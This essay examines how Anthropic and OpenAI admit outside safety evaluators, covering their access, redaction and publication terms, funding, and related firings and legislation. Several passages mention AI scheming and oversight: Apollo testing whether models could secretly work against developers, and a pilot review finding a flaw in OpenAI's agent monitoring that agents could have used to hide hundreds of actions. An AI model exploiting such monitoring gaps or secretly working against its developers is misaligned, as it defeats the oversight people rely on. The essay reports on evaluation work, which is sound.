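In his September essay, Amodei promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside staff who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Altman also promised them "employee-like access". At the end of the month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the accord did not specify how to carry it out.

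The evaluators had published minimum conditions of their own. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less in private negotiations than they had promised in public. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

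This fear is reasonable, because facts that show how risky a model is can also be worth a lot to a competitor. For example, a rival would like to know how much a model speeds up research, and so would anyone worried about AI that improves itself. But this overlap also lets a company remove important evidence about risk and truthfully say it was protecting a trade secret.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said its previous evaluators controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

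These replies don't refute much of the story. A right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control, and a company can shape a report considerably without approving all of it. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. However, the sources were anonymous, and one of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already progressed by 8 October.

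### Anthropic's three tiers

The terms Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October were much closer to Amodei's promise. According to Reuters, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It could still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR could question these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

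UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment. It also compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator.

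METR is the only evaluator so far at the highest of three levels of access:

1. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those at the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
3. The third level gives employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second.

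SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic has good reason to start cautiously, since it can't yet know how well a new evaluator will keep its secrets. But SecureBio now has to review the company that will decide whether to expand its role, and a harsh review may make Anthropic less willing to do so.

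### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and test the company's monitoring. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix faults.

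Apollo published the most detailed terms. Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its announcement of a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and producing two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

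The terms are stricter for anything Apollo learns by talking to staff. Apollo can publish this information only if it can confirm it independently or if OpenAI provides a formal *attestation*, a statement that the information is true. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could check the records for the gap. If it found nothing, it would need OpenAI's attestation to publish the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the report, but not what the engineer had said.

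This rule stops an assessor from publishing office gossip as fact. It also lets the company veto anything that only its staff know, such as a warning spoken in a meeting. The right to report a refusal helps a little, since a report listing six refused attestations would make the company look bad even if readers couldn't tell what they were about.

Staff may also hesitate to talk to the assessors. OpenAI approves a list of employees for Apollo to speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem without her manager knowing is unlikely to approach assessors who must tell the company first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale,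 said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

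Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing credible assessors and giving them useful work, but he doesn't think the agreements fulfil Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. The accord was so vague that almost any outside assessment would satisfy it, while "employee-like access" was specific enough for critics to notice what was missing.

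| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Who chose it | What it can see | Who can stop publication | Can it report redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | METR's donors | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Nobody, but Anthropic can redact | Yes, and dispute them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic | Unclear |
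| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Under negotiation in October | Anthropic, if it treats Faculty as a new firm | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI, November terms | METR's donors | OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from one training run | OpenAI can redact | Yes, if they are major |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Selected models, data and approved staff | OpenAI can redact or refuse to attest | Yes |

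In every row, the company chose its own evaluator. Boise State Public Radio and Mother Jones both published critical reports, but neither outlet mentions whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire.

### One missing reference

An earlier review shows how these terms can work in practice. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and modify. The company planned to train versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI first tried its methods on another model, o4-mini, and asked METR to review them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review.

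OpenAI also limited what the review could cover. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. Within those limits, the review was fairly productive. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed.

In that last recommendation, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI treats a model as dangerous under its own policy. OpenAI first said it made a holistic judgment. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them.

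METR's review originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft on this point. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers drafts confidential, and METR did so. METR explains this in a footnote to the published review and states that its conclusions did not change.

The reference concerned the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met, and readers can't tell whether the earlier draft was clearer about the thresholds. The draft may have been kept private for innocent reasons, since researchers often correct mistakes before publication. The footnote at least shows readers where something is missing, which they would otherwise have had no reason to ask about.

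METR did not always have the right to include such a footnote. In July and August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. So when OpenAI gave its assurance in October that evaluators can report major redactions, this had not been true of its own recent pilot.

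### Holding back without being asked

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood at first received incomplete data from OpenAI, a problem that better publication terms would not solve. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

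But the investigators also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. This worry shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, as Reuters describes. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken would have called this softening a reporting bias. It can arise without a company imposing it, because evaluators who expect to need access again have a reason to be polite. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access has a downside. METR and Redwood deserve credit for including an admission that weakened their own report, but readers still can't tell from it which sentences they softened.

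### What METR published from inside Anthropic

In August, Anthropic said its models had not yet reached a threshold it had set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR spent 11 weeks checking this claim, and its first large report from inside Anthropic appeared on 5 November. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

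METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with deep access therefore publicly questioned an important claim by the company it was evaluating.

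METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which left readers with much less access to the reasons for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

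The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes some of what remained. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including several unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In interviews and informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. These figures support the claim of a speed-up, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, however, is hidden, so readers have to trust METR.

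METR had some credibility on this finding because its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, may not have minded an outsider confirming that its unreleased models are extraordinarily useful. Its willingness to let METR publish this is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a report on a failed safeguard.

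METR's account of the redaction terms also differs from Anthropic's October announcement. Anthropic described the redactions as narrowly defined, but METR wrote that the company could redact any non-public information. The investigation began in August, before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. The next report should make it easier to tell how narrow the new definitions are.

Counting redactions is a poor way to judge these arrangements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto all of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the review was based on a single internal document. The November team saw far more that a competitor would want, and Anthropic redacted far more, but outsiders still learned more from the November report.

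OpenAI's four assessments had barely begun by late November, and Apollo's two reports were still to come.

### How independent is METR?

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments. This protects it from the pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced, since no company can reward a lenient report with more fees. Most of its money comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

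METR's *Updates* records around $71 million in donor commitments over six months, as of August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). With that much money, METR could afford to lose a developer's goodwill, at least financially.

However, developers do give METR "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR could probably buy these with its new funds, but much of its influence depends on access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, which it could not buy.

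METR also has personal connections to AI companies. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* notes that its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, for which the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic and is Dario Amodei's sister. At least one critic has cited these ties in arguing that METR is not really independent.

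The field of AI safety is small, and many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. These links are therefore weak evidence of favouritism, but better evidence that METR and Anthropic's leaders think alike, including in believing that advanced AI could be catastrophic. An evaluator from that circle might be willing to embarrass Anthropic by saying that its models are more dangerous than it admits, but slower to notice that it and Anthropic had both exaggerated the danger. A sceptic of AI risk would want an evaluator from outside the circle to examine the same records.

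METR's reply is its conflict-of-interest policy, under which it tries to reduce conflicts and promises to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. It has also been frank about the limits of its role, and did not present its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement that described this work as informal pilots and said that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

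Mother Jones criticises the quality of METR's work instead of its motives. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. METR's new funding may not fix this quickly, because Barnes has said it was struggling to hire enough researchers. A company that wanted to overwhelm its evaluators might only need to give them all the material at once.

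### Evaluators with clients

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic pays Faculty directly. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

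Warner is right, but what improves a firm's reputation with the public can make it less popular with clients. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry after an unfavourable report as "Is my business going to dry up?" Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a small company whose only customers are three or four AI developers would find it harder.

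Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, although its owners may still accept a better offer. Its work at OpenAI will be mainly for the company's own researchers, and it will publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but a consultant who helps to fix a training run is poorly placed to tell the public whether the resulting model is safe.

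Late disclosure of funding can damage trust even when the work is sound. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. It did not disclose OpenAI's funding until December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it either. The disclosure did not change the problems, but it made people who had trusted the test as independent wonder what else they had not been told. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more.

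METR has the opposite weakness. It needs the developers' permission to do much of its work, although its funding is public and comes from other sources.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

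Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property.

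OpenAI gave a different account in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said it had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their public letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

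The accounts may overlap more than they appear to. If one of the researchers told METR something OpenAI considered secret, he could have believed he was helping an authorised evaluator while the company considered it a leak. An outsider can't say who was right without knowing what the information was. The dismissed researchers also had reputations to protect, and OpenAI had an incentive to describe the matter as a breach of trust.

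Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make evaluations less informative. The three said in their letter that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly, and Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that some feared searches of their personal phones. Evaluators depend on staff to explain strange records and suggest where to look, so if staff are afraid to speak, evaluators could miss information even when the company redacts nothing.

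Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so it did not pull back, at least not completely. But it restricted contact between assessors and staff, and Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

### Pools, grades and licences

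Anthropic's preferred long-term remedy is pooled funding, in which several companies or a government would pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. This would help firms like Faculty, because no single client could cut off their income, but it would do little for METR, which already takes no money from developers. The fund would also change only how evaluators are paid, so a company could still defeat its purpose by choosing which of them to admit.

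Some of Gujarat's other changes would be hard to copy, because there are few evaluators to assign at random and a developer will resist giving an unfamiliar one access to its most valuable secrets. Backchecks look more practical. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of the first evaluator's tests on the same internal model, or confirm that the company had handed over all the records. The missing Hugging Face transcripts suggest that such checks would be worth doing.

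*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal published in January 2026, would grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Its four assurance levels run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Evaluators who can only send questions to a finished model can't support the same claims as those who can inspect its inner workings and training records. With a grade at the top of each report, readers could quickly see that METR's October review of one document and its 11-week November investigation deserve different amounts of trust. Grading would not make auditors more honest, and companies might advertise a high grade as if it meant that the model was safe.

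Legislators have begun by focusing on licensing outside evaluators. In June 2025 the policy nonprofit Fathom proposed that governments license *independent verification organisations* to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. CNBC reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills in September 2026, one creating a framework for these organisations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, has a similar provision, which Fathom helped draft.

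Anthropic supported both California bills in August. OpenAI formally endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, too late to affect whether they passed.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the companies' money and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A lenient evaluator could lose its licence, but the Gujarat board could also strike off dishonest auditors, and auditors there still reported false readings. A state that licenses evaluators without deciding who selects and pays them could end up with a similar market.

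California's registry will list auditors. A public list of audits, with each one entered before anyone knows its result, would address a different weakness by helping readers allow for reports that a company blocks. Suppose an evaluator clears a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2 (both figures are invented), and a reader starts out undecided. If the company hires one evaluator, a favourable report should make the reader 82% confident that the model is safe. If it hires four, who judge independently, and can block the reports it dislikes, a dangerous model has a 59% chance of receiving at least one favourable report. The same report should then leave the reader only 63% confident, but she can't make that correction unless she knows that the company hired four evaluators.
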